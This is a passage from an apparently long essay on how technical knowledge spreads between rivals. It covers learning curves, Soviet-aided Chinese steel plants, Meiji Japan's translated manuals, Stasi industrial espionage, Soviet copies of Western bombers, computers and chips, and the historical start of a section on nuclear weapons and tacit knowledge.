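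For major innovations, then, there seems to be a period in which rivals understand an invention but cannot yet sell their own version. Missing skill may explain the delay, but so may the time needed to build a factory, test the product, get regulatory approval and find customers, since Levin and colleagues defined copying as having a real effect on the market. They did not separate these causes. But the executives they surveyed also thought that only three to five firms could copy a major innovation at all, and six to ten a routine one, which suggests that in most industries few rivals had the absorptive capacity to use leaked knowledge.

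### The learning curve

Learning by making things is easier to measure than the quality of a lead, since firms keep records of output and cost. The usual formula is

unit cost = first-unit cost × (cumulative output)^−b

Cumulative output is everything the firm has made so far, and b measures how fast it learns. Each time cumulative output doubles, unit cost falls by the same percentage. If that percentage is 20, then 2^−b is 0.8 and b is about 0.32. At that rate, if the first unit costs £100, the second costs £80, the fourth £64 and the eighth about £51. Most of the savings come early, because each doubling takes twice as much production as the one before.

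A firm that starts early can therefore have lower costs than a rival that begins later with identical machines and designs. Whether this advantage lasts depends on how much of its experience stays inside the firm. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, estimated how much stays inside for memory chips, using quarterly data on seven generations of chip from 1974 to 1992. Costs fell by about 20 per cent with each doubling of experience, largely because a growing share of the chips worked. A firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one.

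If each doubling of output cuts cost by 20 per cent, a leader that has made eight times as many chips as an otherwise identical follower has a cost of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent of the follower's, when no experience passes between them. If a third of each firm's experience reaches the other, then for each unit the follower has made, it has the benefit of 1 + 8/3 units, or 3.67, and the leader has the benefit of 8 + 1/3, or 8.33. The leader's effective experience is then only 2.27 times the follower's, and its cost is about 77 per cent of the follower's.

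A bigger lead would not help the leader much. The follower always receives a third of the leader's experience, so the leader can never have more than three times as much experience as the follower, and its cost can never fall below about 70 per cent of the follower's.

The cost gap is smaller still when there are more firms in the market. A company with 5 per cent of the world's output to date learns from its own 5 units in every hundred and from a third of the other 95, the equivalent of about 37 units. One with 30 per cent learns from about 53. The larger firm has made six times as many chips, but its costs are only about 11 per cent lower. In a business with thin profit margins, that may still be enough to drive the smaller firm out.

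Two other results from Irwin and Klenow suggest that the lead is weaker. Experience passed between firms in different countries as readily as between firms in the same country, although personal contact is presumably easier at home. Practice on one generation of chips also did little to lower costs on the next, except in two of the seven generations, where it helped somewhat. Followers could therefore usually start a new generation nearly level with the leader, at least on manufacturing cost.

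Irwin and Klenow could not observe the firms' costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares, using an assumed model of how the firms competed. Better equipment from shared suppliers could also lower every firm's costs at once, which would look in the data as if firms were learning from each other. The factor of three is best taken as a rough estimate for one industry in one period.

We also cannot tell from the curve where the learning is kept. A firm's costs might fall because its workers become more skilful, because engineers rewrite the instructions, or because somebody finds a better machine setting and locks it in. Only the first is clearly tacit, and a rival could in principle steal the other two.

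### Firms that forget

A slowdown in production can help show whether costs fall because of workers' skill, since written instructions and machine settings survive a layoff but laid-off workers take their skill with them. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied the records of the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner that Lockheed built in California from around 1970 until the early 1980s. The hours of labour needed per aircraft fell at first, as the formula predicts, but rose again when Lockheed cut production in the later 1970s, even though cumulative output was still growing.

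The standard formula cannot produce that result, because it has cost only falling as cumulative output grows. Benkard got a much better fit by letting past experience fade, so that recent production counts for more than old production. He also found that experience on the early versions of the TriStar carried over only partly to a later one. Layoffs and staff turnover are the natural explanation for the fading, since Lockheed lost people who knew the work and later had to train others.

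If a firm on the memory-chip curve lost 40 per cent of its accumulated experience, its unit cost would rise by about 18 per cent, and a rival that had kept producing would gain on it without learning anything new. If the leader in the earlier example stopped work for long enough, its eight-to-one lead in past output would give it very little cost advantage.

The TriStar is one aircraft from one company, and its costs also rose because a large factory is inefficient when it runs at a low rate. Specialists, for example, have too little to do. This happened at the same time as the loss of skill, so it is hard to say exactly how much of the increase came from lost skill. But Lockheed had its drawings, tools and plant throughout, and these were not enough to keep its costs down.

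## Machines, manuals and training: three historical tests

Few cases of copying show the role of skill as clearly as Lockheed's, because copiers who get outside help usually get machines, documents and teachers together. Economists have found three episodes that let them partly separate these kinds of help. Soviet aid in the 1950s left some Chinese steel plants with both machines and teachers, and others with only machines. In the nineteenth century, the Japanese government had Western technical books translated in bulk. East Germany's spies sent home documents and samples, and their agency logged what arrived.

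### Soviet machines with and without Soviet teachers

In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help China build heavy-industry complexes known as the 156 Projects. Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, studied the steel projects, which comprised 304 plants in 20 clusters. Each plant was meant to duplicate a particular Soviet one. It was to receive Soviet machinery and blueprints, and Soviet experts were to spend about three years training its staff. Engineers would take classes in mathematics, physics and chemistry, supervisors would learn planning and quality control, and technicians would learn to run the new machines.

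The deliveries ran late because Soviet factories could not make the equipment fast enough, and fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed some of it. The experts first had to learn to operate machines that were new even in the Soviet Union, and their translators took longer than expected to learn Chinese. In July 1960, as relations between the two governments broke down, the Soviet Union withdrew its experts and stopped its shipments. By then 98 plants had received machinery and training, 91 had received only machinery, and 115 had received neither and kept using the old Chinese equipment that every plant had started with.

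Chance did much to determine which of three projects, at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan, received Soviet equipment and training. Each was supposed to copy the same blast-furnace plant in Volgograd. The furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan were shipped in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one meant for Taiyuan. Soviet instructors arrived in 1958 and trained the workers at Baotou, but had to go home before they reached Tangshan. Gardner Clark, an American specialist who visited in the early 1960s, found a modern complex at Baotou that used systematic quality control and made good steel. The equipment at Tangshan was just as modern, but the workers copied Soviet designs "without thinking" and scrapped an enormous amount of their output. Taiyuan looked new from a distance, but its machinery dated from the 1930s.

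Giorcelli and Li followed all 304 plants through the annual reports that China's Steel Association compiled from 1949 to 2000. Plants that received only machinery did no better in the first two years than those that received neither kind of help, but were making 12 per cent more steel after seven years. The advantage then shrank, and after twenty years it was no longer statistically significant.

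The effect of training grew over time. Plants with machinery and training made 7.9 per cent more steel than plants with machinery alone after two years, 19.1 per cent more after twenty and 48.7 per cent more after forty. Their advantage in productivity, meaning output after allowing for workers, equipment and materials, grew at nearly the same rate and reached 46.4 per cent after forty years.

Some of the trained plants' advantage came from better daily practice. The Soviet experts taught a sampling method that cut the time for checking the chemistry of molten iron from 50 minutes to two, so workers could catch a bad batch while they were still making it. Trained plants scrapped 7 to 16 per cent less steel than machinery-only plants and did more of their maintenance before anything broke. But much of the long-run gap opened because the Soviet machines became obsolete in the late 1960s, when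 China was largely cut off from foreign suppliers. Trained plants were much more likely to replace them with continuous casting furnaces, and to adopt the basic oxygen process, which removes carbon by blowing oxygen through molten iron. Machinery-only plants were no more likely to do either than plants that had received nothing.

The plants were not assigned to groups at random, so officials might have sent the experts to the most promising plants, which would have done better anyway. Giorcelli and Li found little sign of this. The three groups had similar output, staff and planned Soviet investment beforehand, and their output had followed the same trend for five years. Officials could not easily redirect help, because the machines and the experts' preparation were specific to one plant. After 1960 the government did not give trained plants noticeably more inputs or loans, or noticeably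 more generous quotas. Managers in a planned economy had reasons to exaggerate their output, but customers could check how much steel arrived.

Even if the comparison is sound, it does not isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. A lecture on statistics conveys explicit knowledge, and a manual could have explained the sampling method. The departing experts also took the relevant written materials with them, so plants that missed the training may have missed documents too. No plant got training without machinery, so the data cannot show what teachers would have achieved with the old Chinese equipment.

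The gains also reached plants that were never eligible for Soviet help. The programme included 684 supporting plants, many of which supplied the steel plants or bought from them. Supporting plants linked to a machinery-only plant produced about 10 per cent more than those linked to a plant with neither kind of help, presumably because larger plants bought and sold more. Those linked to a trained plant produced a further 20.3 per cent more, and their productivity was 19.2 per cent higher. Trained plants had opened schools for technicians and ran courses for related factories, so they could pass on what the Soviet experts had taught them. By the late 1990s, universities in their counties were also more likely to offer degrees in science and engineering.

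Economists led by Stephan Heblich studied the same programme by comparing counties that hosted any of the 156 Projects with similar counties that did not, but found that the hosts' early advantage in production had vanished by 2010, because their economies had become too specialised and innovated less. Giorcelli and Li think both results can hold, since a trained plant and its suppliers may stay ahead of other Soviet-aided plants while the surrounding region falls behind the rest of China.

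### Japan's translated manuals

Japan provides the best case for written knowledge. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, searched library catalogues in 33 languages for technical books that a would-be manufacturer could have read. In 1870, 84 per cent of these books were in English, French, German or Italian. There were 71 in Arabic and very few in Japanese. By 1890 there were more technical books in Japanese than in any language except English and French.

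Translators had struggled at first because Japanese had no words for much of the new technology. Cowan, David and Foray list inventing such words among the costs of codification. A publisher had little reason to pay for this, since its competitors could then use the same words for free. The Meiji government, which had taken power in 1868, produced a large technical dictionary and subsidised translation on a huge scale. Government employees made up 74 per cent of the translators.

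Soon afterwards, industry changed suddenly. Japan had opened to free trade in 1858, but 25 years later 80 per cent of its exports were still primary products. Between 1883 and 1896 the share of manufactures in exports tripled, and it then stayed at around 60 per cent until the Second World War.

That timing could be a coincidence, since Japan was also building banks and railways. So Juhász and colleagues tested whether growth was fastest in the industries for which the new books were most useful. They took English-language manuals for each industry and measured how closely their wording matched summaries of British patents issued between 1780 and 1852. The measure is cosine similarity. If a and b are lists of how often each word appears in two texts, then

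similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score equals 1 when the manuals and patents use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 when they share no words. Textile manuals score high because they and the patents both discuss spinning machines and steam engines, while charcoal-making manuals score low. The score depends only on English texts, so Japanese officials' decisions to translate books for industries that were already doing well cannot distort it.

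In Japan, if an industry's score was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher, its exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster between 1880 and 1910. Its productivity grew 1.2 percentage points a year faster, which would add up to more than 40 per cent over thirty years. The pattern was weaker in regions where people spoke English, French, German or Italian. Other regions on average did not show it, and in Asia and in poor countries the industries closest to British technology tended to grow more slowly than the rest. Japan resembled those poorer countries until about 1890, by which time the translations had appeared.

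These comparisons make it hard to attribute Japan's industrial growth to reforms that many countries adopted, such as railways and modern banks. They are less able to rule out other things that were unusual about Japan at the time. Foreign instructors, imported machines and students returning from abroad would have helped most in the industries closest to British technology. If many of them arrived in the same years as the books, the estimates would wrongly attribute some of their effect to the books. The data also link books to industries only through similar wording, with no record of which factory owners read which books. Juhász and colleagues regard technical books as probably necessary for this kind of industrial growth but not sufficient.

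Still, the manuals were far more complete than a journal article about a laser. *The American Cotton Spinner* (1851) covers every part of running a mill, from the building's size and gearing to how to operate and maintain each machine. Japan had no modern textile mills in 1870. By 1910, according to estimates that Juhász and colleagues cite, its output per unit of capital was 96 per cent of Britain's in spinning and 98 per cent in weaving. China's was 79 and 66 per cent, and Chinese readers had few technical books in 1870. Many other things differed between the two countries, but the figures at least show that Japanese workers had learned to run the machines well.

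### What East German spies sent home

East Germany had an educated workforce and an industrial base, but a Western trade embargo limited what it could buy. Its security ministry, the Stasi, recruited engineers and other employees of Western firms to send it technical information, which it passed to state enterprises and laboratories. Some of these had sent in lists of what they wanted. The optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena had a Stasi branch office on site.

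The Stasi recorded the date, source and subject of each item of information in a database that survived the fall of the regime by luck. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the database to estimate how much the stolen information was worth. An earlier version of the paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), describes the data in detail. Between 1968 and 1989, nearly 3,000 informants supplied 189,725 items. Glitz and Meyersson used the Stasi's keywords to match most of the items to 16 industries, and about two thirds of the matched items concerned office machines, computers and electronics.

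They then compared each industry's inflow of information with its later progress. Their measure of progress was total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. In simplified form, the equation is

change in gap over three years = ρ × (items received in the previous three years ÷ output) + other factors

The gap is the logarithm of West German productivity minus the logarithm of East German productivity. The other factors include patenting on each side, the initial gap, and lasting differences between industries. In the 2017 version, ρ was −0.049, with output in millions of euros. An industry that received 1.4 more items per million euros (one standard deviation) therefore narrowed its gap by 0.049 × 1.4, or about 7 per cent, in three years.

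Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage the ratio of East German to West German productivity across the whole economy would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. Their earlier estimate was much smaller. The 2017 version of their paper put West Germany's average lead in 1989 at 189 per cent and calculated that it would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without the spying, which would lower the same ratio by about 2 per cent. The 2017 estimate for electronics was larger, with a West German lead of 416 per cent that would otherwise have been 562 per cent. It is fairly safe to say that the spying helped, but how much it helped overall is uncertain.

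The main threat to this result is that the Stasi did not collect information at random. From the 1970s East Germany's leaders put both money and spies into electronics, so an industry might have caught up because of the money rather than the spying. Glitz and Meyersson used patent applications as a rough control for research spending. They also repeated the analysis using only information from informants who were already in place when the period began, since later decisions could not have influenced where those people worked. Another test used the changes in the flow of information when informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both of these tests gave somewhat larger effects. The stolen information had no effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, as one would expect if East Germany caught up because of the spying rather than a general slowdown in West German industries.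 But the data cover only 16 industries, so there is a good deal of room for error.

Relatively few high-quality items accounted for most of the gain. The gain was larger in industries that were already close to West Germany's level, as one would expect if documents are useful mainly to people who can already do most of what they describe. The items also included physical samples, so the estimate covers reverse engineering as well as reading.

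Spying seems to have reduced the recipients' own research. Industries that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents. A firm that copies a Western design has nothing new to patent, so the drop does not prove that firms employed fewer researchers. But the Stasi's files show that it saw espionage partly as a way to save on research. According to The Journalist's Resource, the Stasi's internal estimates put the savings at about 75 million East German marks. Meyersson, quoted by OODA Loop, a technology news site, called espionage "a way to keep up" and not a strategy for becoming a world leader.

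The historian Kristie Macrakis, who did research in the Stasi archives, considers the Stasi's industrial espionage programme a failure because its secrecy conflicted with the openness good science needs and it drew resources away from East Germany's own innovation. Glitz and Meyersson consider it a success. They compare the result with an East Germany that had no spies, which would probably have been further behind, while Macrakis compares it with what the country might have developed itself with the same effort.

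### What each copier already knew

The age of the technology is one likely reason that Chinese plants with Soviet blueprints fell behind while Japanese industry grew quickly after its manufacturers could read translated books. By the 1880s the British patents in the Japanese study were at least thirty years old, and some were a century old. Mill owners had used the machines for so long that an author could describe the whole business of running them. Soviet experts had barely learned to run their newest blast furnaces, so there was probably no good manual to send. The economists' view of codification, that people write knowledge down once enough users want it, fits the old textile machines better than the new furnaces.

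The copiers also differed in skill. In 1957 fewer than 35 per cent of the engineers and technicians in Chinese factories had any education beyond technical middle school. Soviet training gave them general competence as well as particular techniques, and much of its long-run value came from helping them work with other machines later. East German engineers already had that competence. Research on German reunification, cited in Glitz and Meyersson, found that East German workers' skills transferred well to the West. A stolen report could therefore give East German engineers a specific piece of knowledge they lacked, although espionage helped them much less with advanced memory chips.

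East Germany had what Cohen and Levinthal call the absorptive capacity to use documents, and most Chinese plants did not. This explanation is less secure for Japan, because Juhász and colleagues measured books and exports, not the abilities of Japanese mechanics or managers. Japan may have used its manuals well because its people were unusually well prepared, or any country with the same books might have done as well. The age of the technology and the skill of the workforce also varied together across the cases. An old technology in a country with an unskilled workforce and good translations would help separate them, but none of the three studies covers such a case.

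The effect on later innovation is easier to compare. The trained Chinese plants developed their own steelmaking methods after their teachers had left, whereas the East German industries that relied most on stolen designs patented less. A copier with well-trained engineers may need help only once, but one that relies on stolen designs has to steal each new generation of technology, so it can stay behind even when it takes every document it wants.

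## Soviet copies of Western computers, chips and aircraft

East Germany's spies mostly sent home documents. The Soviet Union also copied finished machines. Its engineers quickly copied a heavy bomber without help from the people who had built the original, but they had much less success when they later copied American computers and microchips.

### The Tu-4 bomber

In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings near Vladivostok, on the Soviet Pacific coast, and a fourth crashed nearby. The B-29 was the most advanced bomber of the war, with pressurised cabins and remote-controlled guns. The United States had refused a Soviet request for B-29s under Lend-Lease, its wartime aid programme, so the Soviet government kept these.

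According to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R.*, Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev in June 1945 to make an exact copy of the B-29, and cancelled the long-range bomber Tupolev was already working on. Tupolev thought his own aircraft could outdo the B-29, but Stalin insisted on an exact copy because one change would lead to others, and each would add delay.

Tupolev's engineers dismantled one B-29, kept another for reference and flew the third. They measured and photographed about 105,000 parts, and a thousand draftsmen made 40,000 detailed drawings. About 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories and institutes worked on the copy, the Tu-4. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), the Tu-4 first flew on 19 May 1947, about 23 months after Stalin's order. It entered full service in 1948 and 1949, four to five years after the B-29's first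 raid, and Soviet factories eventually built about 850.

The B-29 contained plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants that were new to Soviet industry. Engineers analysed what each part was made of, then adapted standard Soviet methods to make suitable materials. The B-29's aluminium skin was a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 millimetres) thick, which Soviet mills could not produce because they worked in metric sizes. Tupolev's team worked out how strong each part had to be and used sheets between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres thick. The finished copy weighed only about 1 per cent more than the original.

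The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber, differed from the original in some parts. It had Soviet engines of similar power, descended from American Wright engines built under licence, and Soviet cannon in place of the American machine guns. Soviet industry could not make tyres large enough, so agents bought them on the war surplus market in the West. But an engineer named Toropov reproduced the remote-controlled gun system, which used analogue computers and which Western observers had thought beyond Soviet ability.

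Soviet engineers reproduced even a repair patch on the B-29's fuselage, but underneath they changed whatever they had to. Stories later spread in the West that they had copied the bomber mindlessly. Leonid Kerber, who worked beside Tupolev and whose memoir is the main source for the project, explained that copying details like the patch protected the team from the secret police, who might have accused them of disobeying Stalin.

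Early Tu-4s had overheating engines, runaway propellers and landing gear that would not extend. Some of these faults may have come from inexperience, but the B-29 had also suffered engine fires and propeller failures. The director of the Tupolev Museum told a panel covered in CBS News' *Piece By Piece*, "Our engines caught on fire as well as the American ones."

The Tu-4 is a serious counterexample to the idea that a copier must spend time with someone who already has the skill, since no Boeing engineer visited Moscow. But Tupolev's team had more to work with than the physicists who tried to build a laser from an article. They had complete working aircraft, several manuals found on board, and an industry that had just built tens of thousands of warplanes. Their absorptive capacity was high, and they lacked only knowledge of this particular product. They had also gained some of the skill earlier,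 through the engine licences. The rest took intensive training. At the first factory, in Kazan, thousands of workers learned new techniques while working 12 to 14 hours a day.

### The Ryad computers

In 1964 IBM introduced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Until then, customers who bought a larger machine usually had to rewrite their software. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (The Digital Antiquarian, 2017) argues that this compatibility made the System/360 very tempting to clone, as did its design for mass production from the start. The Soviet Union and its allies modelled their Unified System, usually known as Ryad, on it and hoped to have 35,000 of the machines running by 1980. Davis and Goodman's *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), the standard contemporary account, describes Ryad as effectively a reverse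 engineering of the System/360.

The decision to copy IBM's System/360 officially dates from December 1969, when the Soviet Union signed an agreement with Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland. But Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked a plan to follow IBM at least five years earlier. According to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980), the Soviet Union and East Germany had tried before the agreement to use the System/360's design in earlier machines, and had failed because their components were not good enough.

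Some leading Soviet designers opposed the decision to copy IBM, including Sergei Lebedev, whose BESM-6 was then the fastest Soviet computer. Bashir Rameev, who had designed the Ural computers, preferred to work with the British firm ICL, which would probably have given Soviet engineers direct contact with experienced designers, something IBM did not offer. The case for IBM was that its design had already succeeded and had an enormous amount of software. Critics have since blamed the decision for ending promising Soviet work, but nobody can know how the Soviet designs would have turned out, and they would have had to use the same weak components.

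The Ryad designers had plenty of explicit knowledge. IBM itself supplied much of the information about its software, which was generally regarded as public. The Soviet Union legally owned some IBM computers and could take part in SHARE, a group of IBM customers who exchanged programs. Spies collected more information. The CIA judged that technical documents, both public and proprietary, had helped the designers more than studying IBM's hardware had.

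Ryad prototypes appeared in 1971 and production began in 1972, about seven years after IBM first delivered the System/360. By then IBM had moved on to the System/370, whose first models went on sale in 1970 and 1971. The second generation of Ryad, which imitated the System/370, reached prototypes in 1976 and was only entering production at the end of the decade. IBM had adopted chips for main memory in 1971, but the first Soviet machines of the second generation still used ferrite cores, an older kind of memory made of tiny magnetic rings. CIA analysts estimated the overall lag in the mid-1970s at about seven years. They expected it to grow, and thought the Soviet bloc would be using computers in the late 1980s comparable to Western models of the early 1970s.

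Some of IBM's code did not work without IBM's circuits. Inside a System/360, a layer of code called microcode broke each instruction into tiny steps and controlled their timing. IBM had written it for the speed of its own components. Ryad's components ran at different speeds, so even a perfect copy of the microcode was practically useless. Soviet engineers seem to have tried using it anyway in one of the first models, the ES-1020, which may explain why the early machines failed. The engineers then had to write their own microcode.

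Larger programs transferred better. The Soviet versions of IBM's operating systems, the software that manages a computer's resources, had all the main features of the originals. They even kept the commands in English, so some operators worked with a dictionary beside them. Yet Western experts estimated that the Soviet bloc took about as long to duplicate this software as IBM had taken to write it. The CIA report gives several reasons. Small differences in hardware caused many faults, young programmers found the work tedious, and it is hard to learn from books how to combine and test the parts of a very large program. Only the last reason involves tacit knowledge in the sense used here.

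Copiers could also miss what Western engineers had learned from failure. The designers of another Soviet model, the ES-1050, mounted its chips on circuit boards with twelve layers. American designers rarely used more than four for a comparable job, because every extra layer meant more faulty boards. CIA analysts suspected that the Soviet team had read the many Western articles praising multilayer boards and did not know that American enthusiasm had faded. American engineers could have told them this in one conversation, so it was relational tacit knowledge, like the fact that laser builders did not need careful machining.

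The best evidence about skill comes from comparing countries within the project. An East German model, the ES-1040, ran an IBM operating system without modification, while Hungarian engineers failed to run an IBM program on a Soviet ES-1020. East Germany and the Soviet Union copied the same design and had access to IBM's documents. The East German machine had better circuit boards and connectors, some close to Western quality, which suggests that experience in precise manufacturing made much of the difference. East German engineers also had easier access to West German technology, so skill was not their only advantage.

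### "Copy it"

The chips inside these computers were harder to copy than the computers. In the early 1960s a Soviet engineer, Boris Malin, came home from a year of study in Pennsylvania with an SN-51, one of the first integrated circuits sold in the United States. Alexander Shokin, who ran the Soviet electronics industry, looked at the chip through a microscope and told Malin and his colleagues to copy it "one-for-one" within three months. The story comes from Chris Miller's history *Chip War*, quoted in The CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025).

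Malin's team opened the package and traced the pattern of transistors and resistors fairly easily, but the pattern did not show how to make the chip. A factory builds a chip on a slice of silicon, using light to print each pattern and then heat and chemicals to change the material underneath. According to The CPU Shack, this took more than 300 operations, and the team had to learn all of them from scratch. It is hard to tell from the finished chip how hot a furnace was or how clean the water had to be. Even if each of 300 steps ruined only 1 per cent of the chips, about 5 per cent would survive.

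About 250 people worked on the problem, developing their own methods of printing patterns and their own automatic machines for washing and coating the silicon. They organised pilot production from 1962 to 1965, but a factory at Fryazino, near Moscow, began making the chips in quantity only in 1969. Texas Instruments had been mass-producing them since 1962. By 1970 several Soviet factories were already making a more useful type of chip.

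Soviet factories making chips for the Ryad computers began with circuit diagrams identical to those of Texas Instruments' popular 7400 series. They ran into production problems, and later versions had an extra transistor in each circuit to stop another transistor from saturating, which makes it slow to switch off. American manufacturers had solved the same problem by adding gold to exactly the right part of the chip, which required fine control of the process. The CIA inferred from this difference that Soviet methods of printing patterns and adding impurities to silicon were five to seven years behind. The extra transistor was a clever solution, so the Soviet engineers understood the circuit well enough to redesign it.

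Asia Times (2022) reports that in the 1980s engineers at Zelenograd, the closed city near Moscow built for microelectronics, pressed to develop their own alternative to a Texas Instruments chip used in American radars. Their superiors told them to copy the American chip and stop independent design. Copying was never total, though. *Looking inside a vintage Soviet TTL logic integrated circuit* (Shirriff, 2020) describes a 1984 chip, of a type used in a Soviet space clock, whose layout had no Western equivalent. The clock needed over a hundred chips, at a time when a single Western chip could run an alarm clock.

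### How far behind were Soviet chips?

Shirriff, drawing on CIA reports, puts the Soviet lag in integrated circuits at about nine years. The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* gives five to ten years or more for information technology as a whole.

Malashevich and Malashevich disagree, claiming in *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics* that Zelenograd's new chips were zero to three years behind the best in the world until about 1980. By their account, Intel brought out a 4-kilobit memory chip in 1974, the Zelenograd plant Angstrem followed in 1975, and both had a 64-kilobit chip in 1979. The elder Malashevich worked for Angstrem, so his view may be generous.

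Both claims could be roughly true, because they measure different things. A laboratory can make a few working samples of a chip long before a factory can make millions cheaply, and Malashevich and Malashevich admit that Soviet output was far behind. There was not enough money to expand the ordinary factories, so Zelenograd's experimental plants had to take on mass production, which left them less capacity to develop new processes. Malashevich and Malashevich date the growing lag from about 1980 and call the plants' extra load the beginning of a "fatal decline".

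East Germany's one-megabit memory chip is an extreme case of the same gap between samples and production. The government ordered it in 1986 from a research centre in Dresden, which developed it with Carl Zeiss Jena. On 12 September 1988 its makers presented the chip to the country's leader, Erich Honecker. According to the Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Speicherbaustein U61000C*, some employees had swapped the original for a similar component shortly before the ceremony, and one of them still has the original.

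East Germany was not far behind in producing its first sample of a one-megabit memory chip. DDR Museum's *GDR 1 megabit memory chip* reports that the Japanese company Toshiba had by then been mass-producing one for two years. But each East German chip would have cost about a hundred times as much as Toshiba's, and Toshiba was already developing a four-megabit version. The difference in cost probably reflects both a low yield (the share of chips that work) and a very small production run. East German engineers had shown that they could make the chip, but the country needed cheap chips for the machine tools it exported.

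### Which explanation fits best

Chips are unusual because the best ones improved so fast. Suppose a copier starts work the day a product appears and always takes D years to match it. It will always be D years behind, however many products it copies. If the number of transistors on the leader's chips doubles every T years, the leader's newest chip has

2^(D/T)

times as many transistors as the copier's. With a doubling time of two years, often called Moore's Law, a two-year lag gives the leader twice as many transistors, but a nine-year lag gives it about 23 times as many. Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US* offers this exponential progress as a main reason why the Soviet Union could not catch up. It explains why the delay was so costly, but it does not explain the delay, since a copier that took only six months would have done fairly well.

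Some of the delay came from export restrictions. The United States and its allies coordinated their controls through a committee called COCOM, so the Soviet Union had to make materials and equipment that Western chip makers bought from specialists. Malashevich and Malashevich say that agents got only tiny quantities past the controls, and that exact copies were impossible because Soviet materials, technology and equipment were different. But a report circulated with the CIA's *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* refers to more than 2,500 pieces of Western chip-making equipment that the Soviet Union had acquired. If that count is right, a shortage of imported tools cannot fully explain the delay. A smuggled machine also arrives without the maker's engineers to install it, repair it and teach people to use it, so the embargo probably held back know-how as well as equipment.

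The effects of poor materials are harder to separate from those of poor skill. Chip making needs very pure silicon and chemicals, and Zelenograd had an institute and plant for special materials. Failures in purification would lower the yield, and so would mistakes by the people running the furnaces. None of these accounts includes the factory records needed to tell the two causes apart.

Planning also discouraged Soviet factory managers from introducing new processes, which could put their output targets at risk. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* blames quarrels between ministries, poor support for customers, and officials' fear that computers might help opponents of the regime. Programmers got little recognition for routine work, and the first State Prize for systems software came only in 1979. The Soviet industry also had no equivalent of the large American civilian market, which Miller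 emphasised in an interview with Freethink. Without those customers, Soviet factories had less reason to produce in volume, and so less opportunity to learn.

Missing process skill could therefore explain a good deal, though nobody can say how much. The three-month order that took about seven years is strong evidence of it, as is the difference between the East German and Soviet computers. *Why China's Technology Theft Poses a Bigger Challenge*, in The Diplomat, reports that Soviet spies looked for unwritten manufacturing know-how, and concludes that the Soviet economy could not absorb Western technology fast enough to catch up.

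The Tu-4 avoided most of these problems. Piston-engined bombers improved slowly, so a copy that arrived four or five years late was still useful. A Tu-4 dropped a Soviet atomic bomb in 1951, though jets had made the aircraft obsolete by the mid-1950s. Export controls mattered little because the Soviets already had the original aircraft and could buy the tyres. Planning incentives mattered little because each ministry had to name an official who would answer for late parts to Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's feared security chief. The Soviets also had much of the necessary skill. Materials were clearly a problem, but the engineers could substitute slightly thicker sheet metal and check that it was strong enough.

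Later leaders also backed microelectronics, so Stalin's backing alone does not explain the difference. Khrushchev approved the Zelenograd centre in 1962, and Honecker's government ordered the megabit chip. Political priority could bring together hundreds of factories whose workers already knew how to work metal and build engines. It was much less effective when nobody in the country had yet learned to run the process and a small error in any of hundreds of steps could ruin the product.

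## Nuclear weapons: copying the first bomb and the claim of uninvention

While Tupolev's engineers were taking the B-29 apart, another Soviet team was trying to copy the atomic bomb that a B-29 had dropped on Nagasaki. The team had a spy's description of the bomb but no bomb to dismantle. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) compared this project with the American one before it and the British, French and Chinese ones after it. They concluded that nuclear weapons depend heavily on tacit knowledge. If so, the world could partly lose the ability to make them after a long enough halt in making them, even if every document survived.

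Most writers on defence assumed the opposite. One group of prominent American scholars compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire, which nobody can undo. Much explicit knowledge did become public early. In 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an official history of the wartime project that explained the general principles, and by 1946 a high-school physics teacher in the Midwest had reportedly used it to calculate the size of a bomb. Students at Princeton and MIT have since drafted roughly feasible designs from unclassified documents.

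MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on the history of the wartime project, interviews with weapons designers, and the record of how other countries got the bomb.

### What surprised the Manhattan Project

The physicists who planned the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, where the United States designed its first bombs, expected the job to be small. Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, wrote in May 1942 that three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory included 43 people, five of them secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

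Some of that growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but much of it came from practical work that nobody had foreseen. The basic idea of the bomb was in place by April 1943, when the theorist Robert Serber explained it to the first recruits in five lectures. The physicist Eugene Wigner had warned his friend Edward Teller against joining the laboratory because he thought the only real difficulty was producing the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes. After that, he believed, anyone could easily put a bomb together.

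Los Alamos had to design equipment that it had expected to get from the Army or Navy, and to learn to refine and shape metals that nobody had handled in quantity. It hired an entomologist and other biologists because they were good at working with tiny samples. The worst setback came in the spring of 1944, when plutonium from the new reactors behaved differently from the laboratory samples, so the planned plutonium bomb would have failed. The laboratory abandoned the design in July, and colleagues had to talk Oppenheimer out of resigning.

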